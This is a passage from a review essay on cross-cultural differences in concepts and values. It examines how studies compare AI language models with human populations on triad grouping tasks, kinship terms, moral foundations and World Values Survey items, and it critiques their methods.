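As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment, though parts of the method exist. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares human choices in word triplets with models' answers and with the choices implied by the models' internal representations. The same comparison with kinship terms could reveal a distinction that a model has learned but does not use in its answers.

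*Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (Karidi, Grossman and Abend, 2024) is the most relevant study of kinship. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in one language, translated them into another, and checked whether the distances from the word to its neighbours followed the same pattern. They did this for 16 languages and compared the results with the database of kinship gaps. Measures based on mBERT, an early multilingual model, correlated substantially with the gaps, but those based on an older type of word vector did not. Even a fairly simple model may therefore pick up some differences between kinship systems. However, they compared the languages only with each other and did not ask speakers which of their relatives are most alike.

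## Grouping by category or by relationship

People who use the same words can disagree about which things belong together. Psychologists study such disagreements with the triad task, in which participants choose the two most closely related of three items. This task is the source of one of the best-known claims about culture and concepts, that people in WEIRD societies are more likely than others to group things by category. Several teams have given the task to AI models, and their results conflict.

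### The triad task

Atari and colleagues use the example of shampoo, hair and beard to distinguish two valid kinds of grouping. Pairing hair with beard is taxonomic, because both belong to one category. Pairing hair with shampoo is thematic, because people use shampoo on hair. Thematic links can also be causal, or connect things found in the same place or at the same time.

In a 1972 study, the psychologist L.-H. Chiu showed children sets of pictures, such as a man, a woman and a child. American children tended to pair the man with the woman, because both are adults. Chinese children tended to pair the woman with the child, because a mother takes care of her child.

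Many cultural psychologists think such choices reflect a broader style of thinking. Analytic thinkers attend mainly to objects and their attributes, while holistic thinkers attend more to context and relationships. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) describes similar differences in other tasks. For example, Japanese participants who watched fish moving on a screen recalled more about the background than Americans did. The difference may begin in early childhood. In studies the paper cites, American mothers playing with a toy truck pointed out its wheels, while Japanese mothers made a game of handing it back and forth.

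### Bilingual students in two languages

Psychologists had usually tested Americans in English and Chinese people in Chinese, so either culture or the language of the test could have produced the difference. Ji and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning bilingual Chinese students to take the test in Chinese or in English. They recruited 119 students in Beijing and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan. They also tested 43 European Americans at Michigan, but only in English, because they could not find enough who read Chinese.

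Each student saw ten test triads, such as monkey, panda and banana, mixed with ten fillers. The score was the number of thematic pairs minus the number of taxonomic pairs, so it could range from −10 to 10. The table leaves out 20 students from Taiwan.

| Chinese students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland, in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland, at Michigan | 4.64 | −0.50 |
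| Hong Kong, at Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore, at Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

The European Americans clearly preferred taxonomic pairs. They differed even from the Chinese students who took the test in English on the same campus, so the test's language cannot explain the whole gap. Language did affect mainland students, who chose more thematic pairs in Chinese than in English, although the largest shift, at Michigan, comes from only 25 people. For students from Hong Kong and Singapore, the differences between the two languages were small enough to be chance.

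A score above zero does not necessarily show a preference for thematic pairs. In the triad of policeman, postman and uniform, two of the three possible pairs are thematic. Across all ten triads, 14 possible pairs were thematic and 11 were taxonomic, so choosing at random would give an average score of about 1. The Hong Kong students scored close to that. Everyone saw the same triads, so this imbalance doesn't explain why the groups differed.

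In a second experiment, each triad had exactly one thematic and one taxonomic pair. 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong took the test in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Beijing students again chose more thematic pairs when tested in Chinese. The Hong Kong students preferred thematic pairs in both languages and showed no sign of a language effect. No Americans took part, so the comparison between Chinese and American students still depends on the first set of triads.

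If some feature of Chinese made people think thematically, Hong Kong students should have shifted as well. Ji and colleagues suggest that the age and setting in which people learn English matter instead. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore learn it early and use it alongside Chinese, so both languages may draw on one set of associations. Mainland students learn it later, at school, and may keep a separate set for each language. But Hong Kong and Singapore are also more Westernised, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that from the effect of learning English early.

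We can't tell from these results whether the language of a prompt should affect how an AI model groups things. A multilingual model learns its languages together, as the Hong Kong students did, but the texts in each language come largely from a different population.

### The co-occurrence account

The usual explanation of these findings is that people in different cultures have different notions of similarity. *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgements using lexical co-occurrence* instead proposes that people everywhere judge similarity in the same way but differ in which things they see and hear together. Someone who often encounters cows and grass together, in a field or in conversation, would tend to pair them.

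Either explanation can account for a higher average rate of thematic choices, but they predict different results for individual triads. The percentages below are invented and show the share of people who choose the thematic pair.

| Triad | Society A | Society B, if its style differs | Society B, if its surroundings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow: grass or chicken | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| carrot: rabbit or peas | 60% | 75% | 50% |
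| Average | 45% | 61% | 50% |

In the third column, a holistic style doubles the odds of a thematic choice on every triad. In the last column, people in Society B hear more about cows and grass than people in Society A, but less about carrots and rabbits. Thematic choices still become more common on average, although they become less common on one triad. A researcher who looked only at averages could mistake this for a difference in style.

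Le, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested the account with 105 triads in the United States, China and Vietnam (*Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics*). After exclusions, they had 119 participants in the United States, 149 in China and 110 in Vietnam, most of them young and well educated. Participants chose the thematic match 56% of the time in the United States, 65% in China and 60% in Vietnam. The difference between China and the United States was statistically reliable, but Vietnam did not differ reliably from either. If East Asian culture in general promotes thematic grouping, Vietnam should have been closer to China.

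Even the Americans chose the thematic match more than half the time, so the claim about WEIRD societies concerns a relative difference. Individual scores overlapped so much that a randomly chosen Chinese participant would choose thematic matches more often than a randomly chosen American only about two times in three.

To estimate what people in each country encounter together, Le and colleagues used fastText, a fairly simple program that gives each word a vector based on the words around it in text. They took separate sets of vectors for English, Mandarin and Vietnamese, which came from Wikipedia and Common Crawl . If d(thematic) is the distance between the vectors for cow and grass, and d(taxonomic) is the distance between those for cow and chicken, the predicted share of thematic choices is

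P(thematic) = d(taxonomic) / [d(taxonomic) + d(thematic)].

In one example, cow and grass are 0.7 apart and cow and chicken are 0.3 apart, so the formula predicts that 30% of people will choose grass. The formula is the same for every country, and only the distances differ.

English vectors best predicted American choices, and Mandarin vectors best predicted Chinese ones. For Vietnamese choices, Mandarin vectors did at least as well as Vietnamese ones. In all three countries, adding vectors from the other two languages improved the predictions, so a country's own text did not capture everything. Le and colleagues suggest that the vectors may simply be noisy, and that more text of any kind helps.

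This is good evidence that differences in text go along with differences in grouping, but it is unclear which causes which. People who think about relationships may write more often about what cows eat, in which case their way of thinking would produce the word statistics. In the toy truck example, the Japanese mothers may have been teaching their children to attend to relationships, or the children may just have heard different words together.

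Le and colleagues try to answer this objection with their filler triads, such as whether a bird is closer to a lizard or a toad. Neither answer is more thematic than the other, so a cultural preference for thematic grouping can't predict which one people will choose. The vectors predicted these answers almost as well as those for the main triads, explaining 26% of the variation compared with 30%. This shows that the vectors capture similarity in general. But the researchers tested each country's filler answers only against vectors from its own language, so the result doesn't show that text explains differences between countries on these items.

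### Words and pictures

The format of the task can also affect the answers. Studies of children often use pictures, while studies of adults tend to use words. In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues gave the same 84 triads to 70 American and 88 Italian adults, showing each person half as words and half as pictures.

Italians made fewer thematic choices with words than with pictures. By the study's estimate, an Italian with an 80% chance of choosing the thematic match from pictures would have about a 70% chance with words. The evidence for this difference is weak because the range of plausible values includes no effect, though only barely. For Americans, the data were inconclusive about whether using words or pictures mattered.

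The difference between the two countries was larger. On a triad where a typical Italian had an 80% chance of choosing the thematic match, a typical American had about a 60% chance. People from southern Italy also made more thematic choices than people from the north. Italy and the United States are both Western, rich and industrialised, so a model that groups things "like people in WEIRD societies" could still match people in one country much more closely than people in the other.

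Most participants chose thematic matches for some triads and taxonomic matches for others, and they largely agreed on which kind of match to choose for each triad. A person's score therefore depends heavily on the triads used. A model's score probably does too, and it means little unless people have judged the same triads in the same format.

### Early tests of GPT

In 2023, two teams gave triads to OpenAI's GPT models and reached opposite conclusions. Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its average with those of 31 human populations, nearly all of whom had taken the task on a website. GPT was closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The team's survey comparison also placed GPT nearest to WEIRD populations.

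This comparison reduces each population to a single number, the average share of thematic choices. Two groups that both choose thematic pairs 40% of the time could do so on entirely different triads. So although GPT chose thematic pairs about as often as Dutch people did, it may not have grouped the same things together. Asking the same questions 1,100 times gives a precise average for those 20 triads, but little evidence of how GPT would handle others.

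Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped items by relationship rather than category 87% and 85% of the time. These shares were higher than the averages for most Chinese provinces in an earlier study. The result depends on only ten triads (sets of three items), because the other ten items in the test were fillers. The scores changed little when the team varied the prompts and the randomness of the answers.

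The two studies may disagree because they used different triads, and people's answers vary a lot from one triad to another. The teams also used different human data, and may have used different versions of GPT and different wording. Jin and colleagues suggest that language models may be holistic because they learn by looking for patterns across a whole text. This is a less likely reason for the disagreement, because GPT learned this way in both studies and answered like northern Europeans in one of them.

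Questionnaires don't resolve the disagreement, because a model that agrees with almost everything will look analytic on one scale and holistic on another. Jin and colleagues also asked the models to rate statements about the self from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.98 on statements that express independence, which psychologists associate with analytic thinking. It also scored well above the human norm on statements that express interdependence, which they associate with holistic thinking.

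These results come from models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the 31 populations on current models.

### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Later studies examined whether a model changes its style with the language of the prompt, as the Mainland students did. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both gave more holistic answers in Chinese and more analytic ones in English.

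MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes tasks in which models judged whether a person's behaviour came from personality or the situation, solved logic puzzles, and estimated how likely things were to change. The team also checked whether the models' answers took account of context and gave ranges rather than single figures. When they asked a model in English to take the role of a Chinese person, its answers moved towards the Chinese pattern. The mixture account of training text would predict this, since both the language and the role give more weight to text by or about Chinese people.

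Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang could not repeat the tests exactly and wrote new items modelled on the published scales. Across eight models, they found almost no overall effect of prompt language. The table compares the main tests in the two studies.

| | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang |
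|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 |
| Items per task | 4–12 | 30–60 |
| Source of items | Mostly published scales | New items based on published scales |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons required | No | Yes |
| Triad task | No | No |

Sun and Wang's larger set of items is a clear improvement, and using new items reduces the chance that a model is repeating answers it saw in training. But Sun and Wang also changed the models and the instructions, so their study can't show which change removed the effect.

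Some of their instructions may have hidden a real difference. They required the models to justify each answer, which could make a model rely more on the details of the scenario and less on its first association. In a sample prompt, they also instructed the model to make no assumptions about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when details were missing. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, according to their summary, they instructed the model to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers more like Chinese ones, so using it in both languages would tend to shrink the gap between them.

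That experiment also appears to average ratings of personal and situational causes together, since the results include only one score per model. If so, a model that shifted from personal to situational explanations could have the same average as before.

Sun and Wang did find some differences between Chinese and English prompts. Their three rating experiments allowed 24 comparisons between the two languages, one for each model in each experiment. Seven differences were statistically significant, while about one would be expected by chance. Chinese prompts raised the ratings in four of those seven cases and lowered them in three. GPT's ratings fell with Chinese prompts in one experiment and rose in another. These results are better evidence that neither language produces a stable style than that language has no effect.

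Both teams set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0, so the models nearly always gave their most likely answer. A Chinese prompt could therefore make a model much more likely to pair "cow" with "grass", but researchers would see no difference if "chicken" were still the most likely answer.

Neither study used triads, so their disagreement isn't direct evidence of whether models group objects differently in Chinese and English. The way people explain a colleague's behaviour and their pairing of a cow with grass may both be signs of a holistic style, but the two need not occur together in a model.

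### GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, did include triads. It compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5 in both languages, asking each question 100 times per model and language at temperature 1, which lets less likely answers appear. The triads were scored as Ji and colleagues had scored them, by subtracting taxonomic choices from thematic ones.

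| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | 8.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | 6.04 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 | |

Both models preferred thematic pairs, GPT-4o, the American model, more strongly than ERNIE, the Chinese one. Language affected them in opposite directions. GPT-4o made more thematic choices in Chinese, as the Mainland students did, while ERNIE made fewer. The bottom row alone doesn't show these effects.

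Hu and colleagues emphasise ERNIE's reversal and conclude that models do not switch between cultural ways of thinking as bilingual people do. That conclusion fits ERNIE better than GPT-4o. The study also tested only one model from each country, so it can't show whether the difference between the two models is related to where they were developed.

The 100 repetitions make the averages precise for these triads, but other triads might give a different result. The paper doesn't state how many triads the models were given, so readers can't convert the scores to percentages. Because the team didn't give the same triads to people, a score of 8.10 doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more or less thematic than Americans or Chinese people.

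The other tasks gave no consistent picture of either model's style:

| Measure | American model | Chinese model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in a generated landscape | 11.53 | 8.10 | 10.71 | 8.91 |
| Background objects in a description of a scene | 8.66 | 12.31 | 10.06 | 10.90 |
| Rating of collective causes of a colleague's lateness (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.17 | 3.05 | 2.93 |

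Psychologists associate higher numbers on all three measures with a holistic style. By that standard, the American system was more holistic when it drew a landscape, but the Chinese one was more holistic when it described a scene. With Chinese prompts, the drawings contained more objects and the descriptions fewer.

The study's design may explain some of this inconsistency. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 described the scenes, but separate image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, drew the landscapes, and there is no strong reason to expect two systems from the same company to share a style. Other AI models counted the objects, and the team did not check their counts against human ones. Longer descriptions also tend to mention more objects, whether or not the model attends more to context.

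The ratings of causes are relevant to the dispute over prompt language. Chinese prompts moved them in the direction that Lu and colleagues reported, but only by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Researchers using different items or instructions could easily miss an effect that small.

### Co-occurrence in language models

The co-occurrence account matters more for language models than for people. People learn about cows by seeing, feeding, eating and hearing about them, and their upbringing may also teach them what to pay attention to. A model trained only on text learns about cows from the words people write about them. The account might therefore explain much of what such a model does even if it is wrong about people.

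Vectors that fastText learned from English text best predicted American choices, and those it learned from Mandarin text best predicted Chinese ones. The program has no upbringing and no habit of attending to objects or to context, so a model can reproduce some of the differences between populations without having an analytic or holistic style.

Text contains evidence for both kinds of grouping. "Cow" and "grass" often appear in the same sentence, which links them thematically. "Cow" and "chicken" often fill the same place in different sentences, such as "The farmer fed the ___", which links them taxonomically. A language model learns both patterns because both help it predict the next word. The wording of the question may determine which one it uses. "Which two are most closely related?" seems more likely to get thematic answers than "Which two are most alike?" Researchers who use different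 wording may therefore get different scores from the same model.

If the mixture account is right, a Chinese prompt should move a model's answer to each triad towards the one Chinese text supports. That could make thematic choices more common on some triads and less common on others, so whether their overall rate rises or falls would depend on the triads in the test.

This may explain ERNIE's reversal. For the triads that Hu and colleagues chose, ERNIE's Chinese training text may have contained weaker thematic links than the English text. But GPT-4o shifted the other way on the same triads, so this explanation also requires that GPT-4o's Chinese training text differed from ERNIE's or that post-training changed one of the models. Researchers could begin to test this by measuring how closely the words in each triad are linked in Chinese and English text.

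A better experiment would give models the 105 triads that Le and colleagues used, in all three languages, and record the probability of each answer instead of one choice. Researchers could then compare the model with American, Chinese and Vietnamese participants on each triad. If a Chinese prompt made the thematic answer more likely on nearly every triad, the model would have something like a holistic style in Chinese. If the prompt made that answer more likely on some triads and less likely on others, in line with how often the words appear together in Chinese text, co-occurrence would be the better explanation. The experiment should also include new triads, because Le and colleagues have put theirs online, where AI developers may have collected them for training.

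Researchers could also use pictures to test models that accept images. Carstensen and colleagues suggest that words may remind people of things they read and hear about together, while pictures remind them of things they see together. A model might therefore match a population's groupings when given the word "cow" but not when given a photograph of a cow.

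## Moral concepts and values

To find out whose morality an AI model shares, most studies give it a survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. The surveys mainly record what people approve of. Two populations can approve of different things and still divide the moral domain into the same concepts, or agree on what is wrong but have different moral concepts.

### Verdicts and categories

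Suppose people in two communities rate how wrong it is to spit on a grave, and the average rating in both is 8 out of 10. People in the first community object because it hurts the dead person's family, and consider it most like mocking a mourner. People in the second object because a grave is sacred, and consider it most like eating forbidden food. A survey of attitudes would find no difference between the communities, even though they categorize the act differently.

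Conversely, two communities may both think of abortion as a question of harm but rate it very differently because they disagree about whether a fetus can be harmed.

### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, a widely used account of how people divide up morality, proposes several separate moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, also called purity (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*). It groups care and fairness as "individualizing" and the other three as "binding". A rival theory holds that people judge an act wrong when they see someone being harmed, so the apparently separate concerns all reduce to harm.

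In 2023, a team including Mohammad Atari and Jonathan Haidt, a founder of moral foundations theory, revised the theory using data from 25 populations, many of them outside the West. They split fairness into equality and proportionality. If two people earn $100 together and one did three-quarters of the work, equality favours $50 each, while proportionality favours $75 and $25. A questionnaire with a single fairness score cannot distinguish people who prefer the equal split from people who prefer the proportional one.

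The revised questionnaire has 36 items. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave it to four models in eight languages and describes how researchers average the items for each of the six foundations. The averages show how much weight a person or model puts on purity, for example, but calculating them assumes that the six categories apply. The 2023 team also examined how the foundations relate to each other and found that the most influential ones differed between populations. This is closer to evidence about concepts, because two populations could care equally about purity but connect it to different concerns.

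### Purity, honour and the limits of morality

Populations also differ in which violations they regard as moral rather than conventional. Psychologists often test this by asking whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, or in a country where everyone accepted it. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas to work would not, so wearing pyjamas to work counts as a violation of convention.

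In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that many find offensive but that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Well-off American students tended to treat these acts as matters of convention or personal choice, while many poorer participants considered them morally wrong. Social class made a bigger difference than which city people lived in, so a country's average can hide differences between classes in what people count as a moral wrong.

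People usually associate purity with food, sex and sacred things, but it may also apply to wealth. *The immorality of too much money*, a study of 20 nations, predicted that people who care more about purity would find excessive wealth more immoral. It also found that people's judgements of excessive wealth are distinct from their judgements of inequality.

The six foundations do not include honour. In some societies a person's worth depends heavily on reputation, and leaving an insult unanswered can count as a moral failing. In 2020 Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani described an Iranian value called *qeirat*, which involves protecting one's female relatives, wider family and country. English has no single word for it, a lexical gap like those in kinship vocabulary. A model's scores on the six foundations would not show whether it has this concept.

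### Comparing GPT with 65 nations

Interviewers for the World Values Survey question representative samples of adults, usually face to face, about subjects such as religion, family, trust, politics and ethics. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues used answers that 94,278 people in 65 nations gave between 2017 and early 2022. They asked GPT the same questions, collected 1,000 answers to each, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data.

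They then calculated a correlation in two steps:

1. For each nation, they correlated people's average answers on all the variables with GPT's average answers. This gave one number per nation for how closely GPT resembled its people.
2. They correlated those numbers with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which earlier researchers had estimated for 49 of the nations.

The correlation was −.70, so GPT resembled people less the further their culture was from that of the United States. Its square is 0.49, which means cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between nations in how closely GPT resembled their people. The relationship remained when the researchers used ranks (−.72) and when they accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries.

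The figure shows only that GPT's resemblance to a nation's people declined with their distance from Americans, not how closely GPT resembled Americans themselves. It also doesn't show that American culture explains the pattern. GPT's resemblance to a nation's people correlated even more strongly with income per head and with the United Nations' index of human development (.85 for both), although these correlations may cover a different set of nations. Many of the 262 variables concern happiness, trust or politics rather than morality.

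### Nearest to Americans but unlike anyone

When Atari and colleagues grouped GPT with the 65 nations, its closest neighbours were the United States and Uruguay. They also used principal components analysis, which combines many survey questions into a few broad dimensions. GPT was near the WEIRD nations on the first two dimensions, which captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier from every human population on the third and fourth.

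An invented example with two dimensions shows how both can be true. Suppose Americans score 9 on the first and 0 on the second, Pakistanis score 3 and 0, and GPT scores 8 and 7. GPT is 7.1 points from the Americans and 8.6 from the Pakistanis, so it is closer to the Americans. But the Americans and the Pakistanis are only 6 points apart, so the two groups are closer to each other than either is to GPT.

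The mixture account of training text does not easily explain why GPT scored outside the human range. If its answers were a weighted average of those of the 65 populations, its score on each dimension would fall between the lowest and highest human scores. One possible explanation is that people who write online differ from survey respondents in the same country. Another is that a model has no health, savings or neighbourhood to report on. Post-training could also have an effect. Atari and colleagues point out that companies' efforts to stop a model producing harmful content may make it less like people in general.

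*Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced many times. Journalists still sometimes present the result as current. For example, MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (March 2026) described it as evidence about "modern AI systems".

### Which part of WEIRD?

Zhou and colleagues compared five models with the same survey. They compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages, which can hide disagreement within a country.

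For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely the model matched them, then compared this ranking with rankings for each letter of WEIRD. They used Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of countries in the same order. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.42 means the rankings agree on 71% of pairs, and 0 means they agree on half. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that a majority of three AI models judged to conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

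| Model | Western | Educated | Industrialized | Rich | Democratic | Conflicts with rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

All five models' answers matched those from democratic countries more clearly than those from rich or industrialized ones. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan.

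Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models less WEIRD may increase the risk of answers that conflict with human rights. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5 and Qwen differ a good deal in how WEIRD they are, but their answers conflict with human rights at almost the same rate. The three models that judged the answers, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also among the models being judged. They also flagged some answers that express no moral view, such as the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in "this country's elections".

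### Asking in other languages

In 2026 several teams tested whether asking models questions in the language of a country's people brings the models' answers closer to those people's own. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four fairly recent models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They asked each question in four ways: without mentioning a country, saying that the user was from the country, telling the model to answer as if it were from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

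The table shows how much closer each model's answers were to people's than its default answers in English were. The default answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from people's on this scale, and a negative number means the gap grew.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
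| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the same scale, but rarely brought them closer to those of the people who speak it. This counts against the mixture account, which predicts that a language cue will recover part of its speakers' pattern. But the team collected only one answer per question in each condition, so they could easily have missed a change in the probabilities, as in the tests of thinking style at temperature 0.

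Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, avoided this problem by asking each question ten times and averaging the answers. They asked an older model, GPT-4o-mini, how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages each country's interviewers had used. The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

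This study comes closest to comparing the structure of a model's moral judgements with that of many populations. Vicario and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of countries, first from people's answers and then from the model's. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between the two countries' ratings across the acts. For example, if people in one country give divorce an 8 and the death penalty a 2, while people in another give them a 5 and a 6, the distance is √((3² + 4²)/2), or about 3.5. If the model gives 7 and 3 in the first country's language and 6 and 5 in the second's, the distance between its answers is only about 1.6.

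Distances between WEIRD and other countries tended to shrink in the model's answers, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The main exception was countries that share a language. The prompts did not name a country, so the model could not distinguish, for example, two countries where all the interviews were in Spanish.

The effect also depended on the subject. GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people did. On personal matters such as divorce and casual sex, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

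Vicario and colleagues formed these subject groups by putting together acts on which the model's answers differed from people's in similar ways. Two acts could share a group because the model makes similar errors about them, even if nobody regards them as the same kind of wrong. The groups are therefore not evidence of how the model or any population divides up morality.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, a study of six models in nine languages, reports that a society's experience of its institutions may leave traces in its language that affect a model's moral reasoning, particularly when the role of institutions in a case is ambiguous.

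### Predicting other people's morals

A model that gives American answers by default might still be able to estimate what people elsewhere think. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. An earlier version of the study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that GPT models tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity.

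This is compatible with what Wedgwood and colleagues found, because they measured improvement on the model's default answers, whereas Zewail and colleagues measured accuracy. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction helped most in countries such as Jordan and Egypt. It brought GPT-5.4's answers 0.114 closer to people's for the three Arabic-speaking countries together, compared with 0.010 for Great Britain. But if a model starts 0.50 away from Jordanians and 0.25 away from Britons, it can move 0.11 closer to Jordanians and still be much less accurate about them than about Britons.

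The predictions also improved unevenly across subjects. All four models did best on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known, and most did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. The models' predictions seem to match a society's broad reputation better than the details of its people's views. Models built for a particular language did not solve the problem. The answers of Jais, an Arabic model, were slightly further from people's answers when it was asked to predict them.

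### How much the wording matters

Forced-choice answers can change with details that have nothing to do with morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the models' judgements shifted. The researchers conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

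Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, most of them small, on ten survey questions used to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map of values. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.11.

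For each model and question, they also compared the noise in the answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation when they reword the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If these are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations the researchers could test.

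This is a good reason to distrust a precise position on the map, but it doesn't show that the models' lean towards Western values is an illusion. Despite its name, σ_culture measures how much models differ from each other rather than how much countries differ. If every model gave nearly the same American answer, the ratio could be high even though all of them were clearly closer to Americans than to Pakistanis. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, also all fell in the self-expression half. But the researchers asked every question in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

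Models also refuse to answer some of the questions that best separate one culture from another. Under all 30 wordings, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic, refused to answer a question about national pride. Dropping such questions leaves researchers with ones on which countries differ less, and rewording them until the model answers may change what they measure.

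### From attitudes to concepts

Even stable survey answers would only report attitudes, but researchers can get some evidence of concepts by looking at which attitudes go together. If people who condemn casual sex also tend to condemn drug use in one country but not in another, the two acts may belong to one category in the first country only. This method is hard to apply to a model. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work showing that models' answers vary too little and do not reproduce the relationships between attitudes found in human samples.

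Yu and colleagues took 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and calculated a direction in each model's internal activity for each of the five original moral foundations. They found that the directions could partly separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation from posts about ordinary social norms. This was already true before post-training, which strengthened the separation in some models and weakened it in others. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of these directions, its questionnaire answers changed accordingly.

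*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions for different moral foundations in three small open models. In the main comparison, their average cosine was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the models represented the foundations as distinct but related. Care and sanctity were the most clearly paired, although moral foundations theory classes care as individualizing and sanctity as binding.

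That result doesn't refute the division, because the test could not have produced a statistically significant result. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the theory's split fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in ten, above the usual threshold of one in twenty.

Both studies also began with the theory's categories. They show that models can distinguish care from loyalty, but not that a model would divide morality this way without being given them. Neither study compared a model with several populations separately. One used labelled Reddit posts as a single human standard, and the other used test sentences written mostly by an AI model.

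A more direct test would use triads of moral violations, such as spitting on a grave, mocking a mourner and eating forbidden food. Researchers could ask people in several countries, and models in the same languages, which two acts in each triad are most alike. Fifteen acts would form 455 triads, enough to build a similarity table for each population and compare the models' tables with it. Participants could also say whether each act would still be wrong if everyone accepted it, which would show where they draw the limits of morality. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

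The choice of acts would matter as much as the choice of objects did in THINGS. If American researchers drew up the list from the six foundations, it might omit acts related to *qeirat*, and Iranians and Americans would look more alike than they are. Researchers would first need to ask people in each country which acts they consider seriously wrong.

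## Differences between individuals in one population

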